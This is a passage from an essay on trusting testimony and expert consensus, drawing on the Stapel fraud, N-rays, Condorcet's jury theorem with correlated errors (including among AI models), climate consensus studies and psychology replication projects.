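In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argued that this kind of knowledge depends on the character of colleagues. A physicist who can't check a co-author's work has to trust him to be truthful, competent and careful, and to know the limits of his competence. Hardwig wrote that such trust must be "at least partially blind", a phrase that Alvin Goldman criticizes in *Experts* (2001).

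In 2011 it emerged that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who took no part in the fraud had worked with him and believed him. As Philip Nickel points out in *Assurance views of testimony*, Stapel met reasonable standards of trustworthiness: he was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to defend. A professor who already had suspicions confirmed them by examining data from studies Stapel said he had run, which linked awareness of the financial crisis to generosity. The professor found inconsistencies in the numbers, according to Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*.

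Hardwig suggested in 1985 that bias and bad faith matter less among fellow experts than between an expert and a layperson, because experts who argue in bad faith "will be found out". But he also wrote in the same paper that scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems suspicious, and a competent fraudster avoids raising suspicion. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds senior co-authors responsible when they have blindly trusted a dishonest colleague, and advises scientists to assess their peers' character as well as they can. This advice is sensible, but Stapel would probably have passed such an assessment.

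People who believed Stapel may still have been justified, like the woman who trusted a certified bridge with an undetectable flaw. But unlike her, his colleagues could have checked by asking for the data. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, reasonable belief should require substantial independent checking, not just a colleague's word.

### Three accounts of why a speaker's word counts

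Bugg told Hardwig that he was confident in his team's measurement. This gave Hardwig some reason to believe the measurement was good, but philosophers disagree about what kind of reason it was.

On the evidential account, Bugg's statement is a sign, as smoke is a sign of fire. Hardwig can ask how often physicists are right about their own experiments and whether Bugg has a motive to exaggerate, and infer that the measurement is probably good. Hume held a view of this kind.

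Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, develops Angus Ross's suggestion that a speaker gives a different kind of reason for belief than evidence does. On this assurance view, a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and you can believe *her* instead of merely drawing conclusions from her behaviour. Edward Hinchman similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust. In Kant's suitcase example, if I pack and then stay at home, someone I had told that I was leaving town could complain, but someone who only saw me packing couldn't.

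Supporters of the assurance view point out that a hearer can pass a challenge back to the speaker. In Nickel's example, a friend named Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If somebody disputes this, you can answer that Frost told you, and Frost then has to defend the claim or withdraw it. If Frost's words were only evidence that you had chosen to rely on, you would seem to have to defend the conclusion yourself.

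Moran also argues that evidence loses its value when we learn that somebody planted it. A detective who discovers that a suspect left a footprint on purpose stops relying on it. Speakers always produce their words on purpose, usually to be believed, so if words were merely evidence we should distrust them all. Peter Graham replies in his review of Moran's book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that the value of planted evidence depends on why somebody left it. A footprint left to frame an innocent man is worthless, but a person might also leave one to show us the way. Graham seems right, because a hearer who knows that a speaker wants to inform her has no reason to distrust his words for being deliberate.

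On the staking view, an assurance has value because of what the speaker stands to lose. Speakers risk complaints, punishment and damage to their reputation if what they say is false, so they have a motive to check first. A hearer who knows this can infer that Bugg would probably not have vouched for the measurement without good grounds. The staking view is therefore a version of the evidential account, since it treats his willingness to take the risk as evidence, but it also gives a role to the responsibility that Moran describes. Graham thinks that Moran's own explanation of why a hearer should find an assurance convincing must be something like this.

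### The eavesdropper and the sincere but unreliable speaker

Jennifer Lackey, whose account of group justification came up in the first section, has raised two objections to the assurance view. Frederick Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, quotes her example of an eavesdropper. Ben and Kate think they are alone in the office, but Earl overhears Ben tell Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Ben's statement is true and well founded, and Earl knows as much as Kate does about Ben's reliability. Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, but it seems obvious that Earl has just as good a reason to believe it as she does.

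Ross and Hinchman can reply that Ben's relation to Kate is special. If he turns out to be untrustworthy, she can resent it in a way that Earl can't, and if she refuses to believe him, he can feel slighted. Even if so, neither fact makes the affair more probable for Kate than for Earl. Schmitt supports this point with an example. Suppose Kate accepts Ben's invitation to trust him, and somebody then threatens to hurt her if she trusts him. The threat can outweigh any reason she had for keeping to the invitation, just as it could outweigh her reason for going to a dinner she had agreed to attend. But it can't outweigh a reason for thinking that the affair is real, since it has nothing to do with the affair. So the reason that comes from accepting an invitation must be a reason to act, not a reason to think the claim is true.

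The other objection concerns a speaker who is sincere but unreliable. A technician on the charm experiment might have a light detector that is badly out of adjustment. He believes its readings, takes full responsibility for them and would be ashamed to be wrong. He gives a colleague a good assurance, but that doesn't make the readings accurate. As Nickel puts it, a verbal guarantee alone doesn't improve the hearer's position, because the speaker may be lying, careless or incompetent.

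Moran's answer, as Schmitt reconstructs it, has two stages. In the first, the act of assurance turns the speaker's words into a reason for belief of some kind. Moran imagines overhearing somebody say "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain". Until you know whether the speaker is telling anyone anything, you can't sensibly ask whether he is reliable about Spanish weather. In the second stage, background conditions, including the speaker's sincerity and whether he has taken proper care over the belief, decide whether the reason is good. On this account, Earl gets a reason because Ben gave his assurance to somebody, even though it wasn't Earl. The technician's colleague also gets a reason, but a bad one.

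Schmitt doubts the first stage. Suppose you overhear a man answering a question and take him to be informing the person who asked. Later you learn that he was taking an oral exam, where candidates answer questions without vouching for anything to the examiner. You wouldn't conclude that you never had any reason to believe him. At the second stage, Moran himself concedes that the background conditions can be evidential. A hearer deciding whether Ben's word is good enough must therefore ask about his honesty and competence, just as she would on the evidential account.

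Hinchman has a better argument that assurance contributes something of its own. Nickel illustrates it with Henrik, who wants to know whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and Serena, who has looked at them. Suppose Henrik had a machine that could read her mind and learned that she believes they are safe. He has recently had food poisoning, and her standards may be lower than his, so her belief might not settle the question for him. If she tells him they are safe, knowing what he needs, she can adjust what she says to his standards. The charm paper did something similar for its readers. It reported 47 events but based its result on the 37 that passed tests meant to ensure they were genuine. Being told something therefore has an advantage over merely observing what people believe. But the evidential account can explain this advantage too, because Henrik's knowledge that Serena speaks with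 his standards in mind is more evidence that the food is safe enough for him.

The staking view can account for the eavesdropper. Graham compares him to a driver on a road with a speed limit. Only the police can fine people, but every driver who knows about the fines has the same reason to expect others to keep roughly to the limit. Similarly, Earl can reason from the trouble Ben would be in with Kate if he were wrong. The staking view accounts less well for the technician. He risks as much as anyone, but the risk doesn't lead him to fix his detector because he has no idea it is faulty. Stapel also had a great deal to lose, and that evidently didn't stop him. So a risked reputation is good evidence only if the speaker expects an error to be discovered and could avoid making one by taking care. The charm team seem to have met the first condition, since Bugg expected rivals to produce a better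 measurement within three years.

All this favours the evidential account of why it is reasonable to believe what we are told, with the speaker's stake as one piece of evidence among others. The assurance view is more persuasive about what speakers and hearers owe each other. Someone who relied on the charm result and found it wrong could complain to any of the paper's 99 authors, although none of them could have defended all of it alone.

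### Choosing between two experts

A layperson's problem becomes harder when experts contradict each other. Hardwig allowed that laypeople can sometimes rank experts by asking other experts. When that fails, he thought, laypeople must either suspend judgment or choose on some basis that isn't rational. Goldman is more hopeful. He thinks a layperson who can't assess two experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking one has better reasons, and he lists five kinds of evidence that could supply those grounds.

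Suppose a homeowner who knows nothing about soil finds a long crack in her wall at the end of a dry summer. An engineer named Hall tells her the foundations are sinking and need expensive work. Another, named Price, tells her the clay under the house has shrunk and the crack will close over the winter.

She can start with their arguments. Most of what the engineers say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether it is true. But she can notice how the argument goes. If Price answers every point that Hall makes, while Hall never explains why the crack appeared only after the dry weather, this is some sign that Price understands the problem better. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because she is judging the arguer's expertise and not the argument itself. He warns that a quick and polished reply may show only practice in debating. (The experiments with AI advisers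 later in this report test how well lay judges do when they hear two opposed sides.)

She can also ask how many other engineers agree with each of them. If three more side with Hall but all relied on Hall's soil survey, their agreement adds little, for reasons the next section explains.

We can also consider how other experts rate the two engineers, including any formal qualifications from professional bodies. If Price is a chartered engineer and Hall is not, that favours Price. Goldman treats a qualification as a kind of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. A qualification is therefore only as good as its field. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials. Records of qualifications can also be wrong, as the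 builders of the Miami bridge discovered.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. If Hall's firm would do the foundation work and Price would earn nothing either way, the homeowner has a reason to give Price more weight, even if Hall is sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of company-sponsored ones. The gap needn't all be bias, since drug companies may choose to pay for studies of the drugs that look most promising, but it is large enough to matter. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the experts she might ask have it too.

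Goldman thinks that past track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson who can't judge the engineers' present claims can still use their records, he argues, because a claim that is beyond her when an expert makes it can be easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Price's prediction is similar, because by spring anyone with a ruler can tell whether a crack has closed. If Price made the same prediction about ten other houses in the area and was right about nine, the homeowner has good evidence without learning anything about clay. She would also want to know how often cracks like these close anyway, because if nearly all of them do, nine out of ten isn't impressive.

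Often no such record is available. Goldman mentions jurors, who can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right. If both engineers agree that the wall is safe for now, though, the homeowner can measure the crack in the autumn and again in the spring.

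## When agreement is evidence: N-rays and global warming

By the end of 1904, dozens of scientists had reported seeing N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. Today, nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Someone who can't check either claim needs more than a count of supporters to tell the two cases apart. The homeowner with the cracked wall had a similar problem when three more engineers agreed with Hall, because all three had relied on Hall's soil survey.

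### How people saw N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. Physicists expected to find new kinds of radiation, because Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays in 1895 and Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity a year later. Blondlot was studying X-rays when he noticed that a small electric spark seemed to brighten, and he concluded that something other than X-rays was responsible.

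Observers detected the rays mostly by eye. They sat in a dark room and judged whether a spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint had become slightly brighter. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) describes another common experiment, in which somebody held a bar of tempered steel near a clock in a dark room and tried to read the time. Using such methods, French scientists reported N-rays from nearly everything, including human nerves and muscles. They said that green wood gave off none and that chloroform could reduce the emission from a steel bar.

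Augustin Charpentier, who also worked in Nancy, confirmed the rays, and so did Jean Becquerel, Henri's son. The Spectator gives a total of 176 original papers on them between 1903 and 1906. Later historians have put the total at about 300 articles by some 120 scientists. But physicists never reached near-unanimous agreement that N-rays existed. Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain failed to see the rays, as did Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany. Some French scientists replied that only the more sensitive brains of the Latin races could make them out, since fog had dulled the British and beer had dulled the Germans.

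In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in Nancy, and on 29 September the journal *Nature* published his letter about it. *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, by the psychologist Terence Hines, reprints the letter in full. Wood admitted that he went "in a doubting frame of mind". His hosts showed him a spark that was supposed to dim when a hand blocked the rays. When he saw no change, they told him his eyes weren't sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and say when his hand was in the way. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

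Next they showed Wood an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. He removed the prism in the dark, and this didn't seem to change where the experimenter found the bright places. He also asked the experimenter and an assistant to work out which way round the prism was, and they were wrong in all three trials. (This proves little by itself, since someone guessing between left and right will be wrong three times running one time in eight.) Later he secretly replaced a steel file with a piece of wood of the same size. His colleague, who had said the file made a clock face easier to see, noticed no difference.

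Blondlot's side also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. Wood pointed out that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 percent anyway. The experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds and knew which image he was exposing, so he could have favoured one without meaning to.

### One man's word, and other people's failures

Only Wood knew what he had done in the dark, so the most famous evidence against N-rays is itself testimony. In "The Theatre of the Blind" (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore criticised historians for taking Wood's story at face value when they would never take Blondlot's that way. The story has also gained detail in the retelling. In *September 1904*, a history column from the American Physical Society, Wood removes the prism, asks Blondlot to repeat the observation, and hears him insist that he sees the same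 pattern. In his letter, Wood names neither Blondlot nor the laboratory, and writes only that removing the prism "did not seem to interfere".

Kelvin, Crookes, Rubens and Lummer also failed to see N-rays, and their failures matter because they don't depend on Wood's honesty. But an observer may fail to see something faint because of poor eyesight or badly adjusted apparatus. Wood's tests avoid this problem because he used Blondlot's own laboratory and observers. Each kind of evidence makes up for the other's main weakness, so together they are much stronger than either alone.

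A French journal, the *Revue Scientifique*, proposed a test that would not have relied on anyone's word. Somebody would seal tempered steel in some boxes and lead in identical ones, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which held the steel. The Spectator reports that he refused because the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial". He left everyone to form an opinion from their own experiments or from confidence in other people's. According to the historian Mary Jo Nye, whom Hines quotes, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more report confirming the rays after Wood's letter.

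The people who confirmed N-rays were looking for tiny changes in brightness at the limit of what an eye can see, and they usually knew when a change was supposed to happen. It is unlikely that they were all dishonest or incompetent. The French psychologist Henri Piéron concluded in 1907 that they had misled themselves through auto-suggestion. Auto-suggestion could mislead a man working alone in Paris as easily as one in Nancy, and the two would then agree.

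### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

Condorcet's theorem shows how strong agreement would be as evidence without this problem. It assumes that judges err independently and that each is more often right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such judges to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. If 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

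Jurors who vote by secret ballot may still share a cause of error, such as a lying witness they all heard or a hot courtroom that makes them all sleepy.

Looking separately at the cases with honest witnesses and the cases with lying ones doesn't save the theorem. Within each group, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent. But the competence assumption then fails in some cases, because most jurors who hear a convincing liar will get the verdict wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, since making one assumption plausible tends to make the other implausible.

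Suppose the evidence is good in three cases out of four, and each judge is then right 70 percent of the time. In the remaining cases it is misleading, and each judge is right only 30 percent of the time. Overall, each judge is right 60 percent of the time, as before. But a majority of 101 is now almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. Adding judges can't improve this, although adding a different kind of evidence could.

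Statisticians often describe shared error with a correlation *r*, which is 0 when the judges' errors are independent and 1 when they always err together. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, then *n* judges are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The average of *n* correlated judgments varies from case to case as much as the average of that smaller number of independent judgments would. For 101 judges whose errors correlate at 0.2, the formula gives 101/21, or about five. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 68 percent of the time, far below 98. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes a proof that the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is exactly five. A thousand more judges would add almost nothing.

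This calculation is an approximation and not part of Condorcet's theorem. The formula measures how much the group's average varies, which doesn't determine how often its majority is right. In the example with misleading evidence, the errors correlate at 0.125, so by the formula the group is worth at most eight judges. The majority of eight judges would be right a little less often than the group's actual 75 percent. *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* identifies a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on a jury's competence. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for judges who all share one random disturbance. If we set the disturbance so that errors correlate at 0.2, the majority of even an unlimited number of our judges would be right only about 67 percent of the time, which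 is close to the approximation.

Researchers can measure correlated error in language models by giving many models the same questions and comparing their answers with known ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

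Unanimity is much less reassuring when people share errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels whose members are each right 70 percent of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a moderate common influence, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with a stronger one about once in 66. To the person asking, fourteen identical answers look the same in all three cases.

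### Followers

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts, one of which is how many others agree with them. He used probabilities to explain when one more supporter counts. Suppose Blondlot says he sees N-rays, and then a second person reports seeing them too. Given what Blondlot had already said, we compare how likely the second person was to agree if the rays are real with how likely they were to agree if the rays aren't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and we multiply our odds that the rays are real by it.

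Suppose you think the odds are even, and a careful physicist would confirm the rays 80 percent of the time if they were real and 20 percent of the time if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her agreement moves your odds to four to one. Now suppose an assistant sees whatever his professor sees. He would have agreed with certainty either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A hundred such assistants leave them there too. Goldman calls a person like this a non-discriminating reflector. (Something similar may have happened in Nancy, where an assistant who confirmed every observation may have helped to mislead Blondlot.)

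Scientists' agreement can be evidence even if they have read each other's work. A physicist who studies Blondlot's paper and then agrees with it has been influenced by him, but her agreement is still evidence as long as she would probably have objected to a mistake. Agreement is valuable to an outsider when the people who agree would probably have disagreed if the claim were false.

Choosing whom to follow can also take some skill. If the assistant had refused posts with several worse physicists, his loyalty to Blondlot would be some evidence of Blondlot's general ability. But we would learn nothing from it about N-rays that we couldn't learn from Blondlot's reputation.

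### Groups that settle too early

Even scientists who collect their own data and reason well can agree on a mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman described a computer model of this in "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010). We can think of his scientists as doctors choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate everybody knows, and a new one that is in fact better. Each doctor gives patients the treatment she currently thinks is better, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

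Suppose an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and a new one cures 55 percent. If a doctor tries the new one on ten patients, there is about a 26 percent chance that four or fewer will recover, which makes it look worse than the old one. If every doctor hears about an unlucky run like this, they may all give up the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct them. If the doctors talk to only a few colleagues each, some won't hear the bad news in time and will keep using the new treatment. Zollman found that less connected groups reached the right answer more often, but took longer.

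His real example was stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria for decades. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand patients and found none, but he had used a stain that didn't show the bacteria well. Most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor then tested how far the result depends on Zollman's settings ("In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?", 2017). They reported that extra communication does harm only when the problem is hard, which in the model means few researchers, small studies, and two options that are almost equally good. Otherwise, connected groups do about as well and settle on an answer sooner. So the model gives us reason to worry about a young field with little data, but much less reason to worry about one in which thousands of people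 have worked for decades.

### Counting the climate literature

Climate science is such a field, and several teams have tried to measure how far it agrees that people are causing global warming. The historian Naomi Oreskes published the best-known early count in *Science* in 2004. She compared 928 abstracts, published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003 and listed in a database under "global climate change", with the statement that most of the warming of the previous fifty years was probably due to greenhouse gases. She judged that 75 percent accepted the statement, explicitly or implicitly. The other 25 percent dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the 928 rejected it. The social anthropologist Benny Peiser claimed that 34 abstracts rejected or doubted the statement, but he later conceded that most of them did not.

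John Cook and colleagues (2013) used a much larger sample of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it. They disagreed about a third of the time at first. They then compared notes, and a third person settled the remaining disputes. About 66 percent of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6 percent endorsed human causation, 0.7 percent rejected it and 0.3 percent expressed uncertainty. The famous figure of 97 percent is the share of endorsements after excluding the abstracts with no position.

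The volunteers came from Cook's website, which rebuts climate scepticism, so they weren't neutral. As a check, the team invited the papers' own authors to rate them. Of the papers these authors rated as taking a position, 97 percent again endorsed human causation. Only 14 percent of the invited authors replied, though, and those who did may not be typical. The economist Richard Tol argued in 2014 that the volunteers' errors had raised their figure, which he put nearer 91 percent. Cook's team answered that his correction required some 300 sceptical abstracts that nobody could find. Tol himself did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

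David Legates and colleagues objected instead that only 64 of the abstracts, by Cook's own count, said outright that people had caused more than half of the warming. They accepted only 41 of these and concluded that the consensus was 0.3 percent. But they divided by all 11,944 abstracts, so they counted every author who hadn't mentioned the subject as failing to agree.

Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry (2021) made nearly the opposite choice, counting papers that took no position as agreement in their headline figure. In a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, they found four sceptical ones and reported agreement above 99 percent. One reason to count silence as agreement is that scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, but an author may also be silent because she has no view. Leaving out the silent papers still gives a figure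 above 99 percent, so the choice makes little difference here.

Surveys can measure opinions that abstracts may not reveal. Of the 2,780 Earth scientists who answered a survey by Krista Myers and colleagues (2021), 91 percent agreed that people are causing climate change. All of the climate experts who had published most on the subject agreed that the warming is mostly human-caused. As with belief in God among philosophers of religion, the higher figure among specialists may partly reflect who chooses the field.

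These counts seem good enough to establish that scientists agree, but they are a poorer measure of how much independent evidence the agreement represents. An agronomist who writes about wheat in a warmer world may be taking climate physicists' word that people are causing the warming. Her abstract counts as an endorsement, but on the question of cause she may be close to one of Goldman's followers. An outsider should therefore care less about whether the figure is 97 or 99 percent than about how the people who study the causes of warming came to agree.

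### What best explains the agreement

In "When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?" (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asks what best explains a community's agreement. People may agree because they know something, because they share interests or prejudices, or by luck. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold. The people who agree must mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same standards of evidence, which he calls social calibration. Their agreement must appear to rest on different lines of evidence that support the same conclusion. And they must be socially diverse, for example in nationality, politics and source of funding, so that no single interest or prejudice is likely to explain their agreement.

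Support for N-rays was not very diverse, since most of it came from France and much of it from one city. The evidence may also have looked more varied than it was. Blondlot's supporters could cite experiments with sparks, phosphorescent paint, clock faces, steel and nerves, but nearly all of these depended on somebody's impression of a faint light. The photographs were the main exception, but the person exposing the plate knew which result to expect.

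The evidence for global warming is much more varied. John Tyndall showed in a laboratory in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air has shifted as burning fossil fuels would shift it. Land thermometers, ocean instruments and satellites all show warming. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, which is what extra carbon dioxide should cause. A brighter sun should have warmed both. An error in one kind of evidence, such as a faulty thermometer, can't explain the rest of the evidence.

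For some years, a satellite record compiled by John Christy and Roy Spencer, both critics of mainstream climate science, showed little or no warming in the lower atmosphere, contrary to other evidence. Other researchers found in 1998 and 2005 that the record didn't properly allow for changes in the satellites' orbits. Christy and Spencer accepted corrections, and their record now shows warming. Agreement reached this way is stronger evidence than agreement among people who never had to explain a contrary result.

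Climate science also meets the diversity condition fairly well. In 2005 the national academies of eleven countries, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Brazil, jointly stated that most of the recent warming was probably due to human activities, although their governments wanted different climate policies. Even more telling, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in 2023 that scientists at the oil company Exxon had privately predicted warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, close to what academic scientists predicted, even though their employer had good reason to prefer another answer. Diversity of political opinion is harder to show, since academic scientists in some countries lean to the left.

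"People are causing global warming" can mean that they contribute to it or that they cause most of it. Oreskes used the stronger claim as her standard, while most of Cook's endorsements support only the weaker one. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body that assesses the research, is more exact. Its best estimate is that people caused 1.07 degrees of warming up to the 2010s, compared with 1.06 degrees observed, so by that estimate people caused essentially all of it.

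Climate scientists don't agree equally on everything. The panel's likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is wide, at 2.5 to 4 degrees. Computer models are one source for that range, and Reto Knutti and colleagues have shown that many models share code and make similar errors. Agreement among thirty models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent ones would be, as it was with the judges.

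Miller's conditions don't guarantee truth, and an outsider can apply them only to what she can see. A newspaper reader in 1904 might well have thought that sparks, paint and clocks were three separate lines of evidence. She could have done better by asking whether one mistake could explain all three, and for N-rays it fairly obviously could. Nobody has proposed a single mistake that would explain the evidence on warming.

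### Dissent made to order

If agreement among experts is evidence for a claim, a company that would lose money from people believing the claim has a reason to make experts seem divided. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson included the sentence "Doubt is our product". The company only had to persuade people that scientists were still arguing, without having to show that cigarettes were safe.

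In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway trace how a small group of scientists carried this approach from tobacco to other subjects, including the climate. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist who had advised a tobacco company on its research funding, wrote the cover letter for the 1998 Oregon Petition, which opposed limits on greenhouse gases. The petition eventually gathered more than 31,000 names. Anyone with a science degree could sign, and very few of the signers worked on climate, so the petition shows how weak a count of signatures can be as evidence.

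Some of the people who paid to spread doubt about global warming had been told that the doubt was unfounded. The Global Climate Coalition represented oil, coal and car companies. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft document that the basis for a human effect on climate "is well established and cannot be denied". Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* in 2009 that the coalition had meanwhile been telling politicians and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases was not well understood.

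An interested party can mislead people without lying. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner showed this in "How to Beat Science and Influence People" (2020) by adding a propagandist to a model like Zollman's. In the example of the two treatments, about 26 of every 100 ten-patient trials will make the better treatment look worse. A propagandist can send only those 26 to a legislator, who then sees honest studies that all favour the worse treatment. The doctors, who see all 100, agree on the better one. This strategy depends on small studies. With a thousand patients in each trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would favour the worse treatment, so the propagandist would have almost nothing to send.

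### Can anyone tell harmful dissent from useful dissent?

Most philosophers of science think dissent is usually good for science because it exposes mistakes. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent does more harm than good. Climate scientists have had to spend time repeatedly answering the same objections, and some have received threats. Biddle and Leuschner worry that scientists under this pressure will avoid certain topics or understate their conclusions.

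They propose four conditions that together mark dissent as harmful. First, wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences. Second, the dissenting research breaks established standards of the field. Third, it accepts more risk to the public to reduce the risk to producers, such as companies that might face needless regulation. Fourth, these two risks fall largely on different people. Much industry-funded work against climate science seems to meet these conditions. For example, a badly designed study that denied warming and was paid for by a coal company would meet all four.

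In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that nobody has found criteria that reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent, and that trying to discourage harmful dissent will discourage useful dissent too. Research standards are an unreliable test because good critics sometimes object to the standards themselves. They also think that dissent gets too much of the blame for bad policy, since people can accept the science and still oppose a carbon tax because of what it would cost them. Nor do they think that people who distrust scientists will trust them more after seeing them silence opponents.

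De Melo-Martín and Intemann seem right about silencing people, since whoever enforced the criteria would often be defending the very claim in dispute. But a reader deciding what to believe doesn't have to silence anyone. She can give little weight to a study that breaks ordinary standards and comes from a party with something to lose, and still be glad that its authors were free to publish it. She can also watch what dissenters do when somebody answers them. (Responding to criticism is among the norms that the philosopher Helen Longino sets for scientific communities.)

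Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted the standard temperature records and led a project to recalculate them. Part of the money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company has large oil interests. Muller's doubts and funding would have made him easy to misjudge, but his team published its data and methods and examined the sceptics' specific complaints, such as the possibility that growing cities had warmed the thermometers. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause.

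## Psychology's replication projects and the standards of criticism

Muller confirmed the temperature records he had doubted, but psychologists who repeated well-known experiments from their field often could not get the original result. The original papers had passed peer review, in which a journal asks other experts whether a paper is good enough to publish, and many of the findings had become widely accepted.

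Psychologists had reported that holding a warm pack makes people see others as warmer, and that remembering a bad deed makes a room look darker. In his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option" for such research on how small cues influence people. Other researchers then retested a set of often-cited findings, including these two, for a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology*. According to *Psychology, replication & beyond*, 10 of the 13 studies failed to confirm the original result. In 2017 Kahneman admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

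Also in 2011, the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In one, students guessed which of two curtains hid a picture before the computer had chosen where to put it. They were right 53 percent of the time when the picture was erotic, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Few psychologists believed him. But Bem had used the field's ordinary methods, so anyone who rejected his conclusion had reason to worry about other findings based on the same methods.

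### The 2015 project and SCORE

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration gave the first large-scale estimate of how often psychological findings replicate. Its 270 members repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. The organisers released only a few articles at a time, which limited the teams' freedom to pick easy targets, although some studies that needed monkeys or brain scanners went unclaimed. Each team normally repeated the last experiment in its article. It asked the original authors for their materials and comments, and publicly registered its plan before collecting data.

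Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if a result at least that strong would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result, and 35 of these gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If all the original effects had been real and as large as reported, the teams could have expected about 89 to do so. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology, which studies such things as memory and attention, recurred, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

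The largest recent results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. The programme began with a random sample of papers, but teams could repeat only the studies they had the money and skills for. Outside reviewers examined each plan in advance, joined by an original author if one was willing. The typical replication had 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original.

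Findings from about half of the papers replicated, including 28.4 of the 58 in psychology. The count is fractional because teams tested several claims from some papers. This doesn't show that psychology had improved since the 2015 project, because the two projects took papers from different journals and SCORE's replications were much larger.

Both projects measured success in several ways. The table shows some of these measures, with effects expressed as correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The typical correlations are averages for the 2015 project and medians for SCORE.

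| Measure | 2015 project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effect in the original direction | 36% | 49% |
| Original effect within the replication's margin of error | 47% | 29% |
| Significant effect after combining both studies | 68% | 75% |
| Typical correlation in the original studies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Typical correlation in the replications | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Combining the original studies with the replications gives the highest replication rates, partly because it counts the original evidence again, and that evidence was nearly always positive. A replication can fail the margin-of-error test by finding a real but much smaller effect. On every measure, though, a large share of the findings failed.

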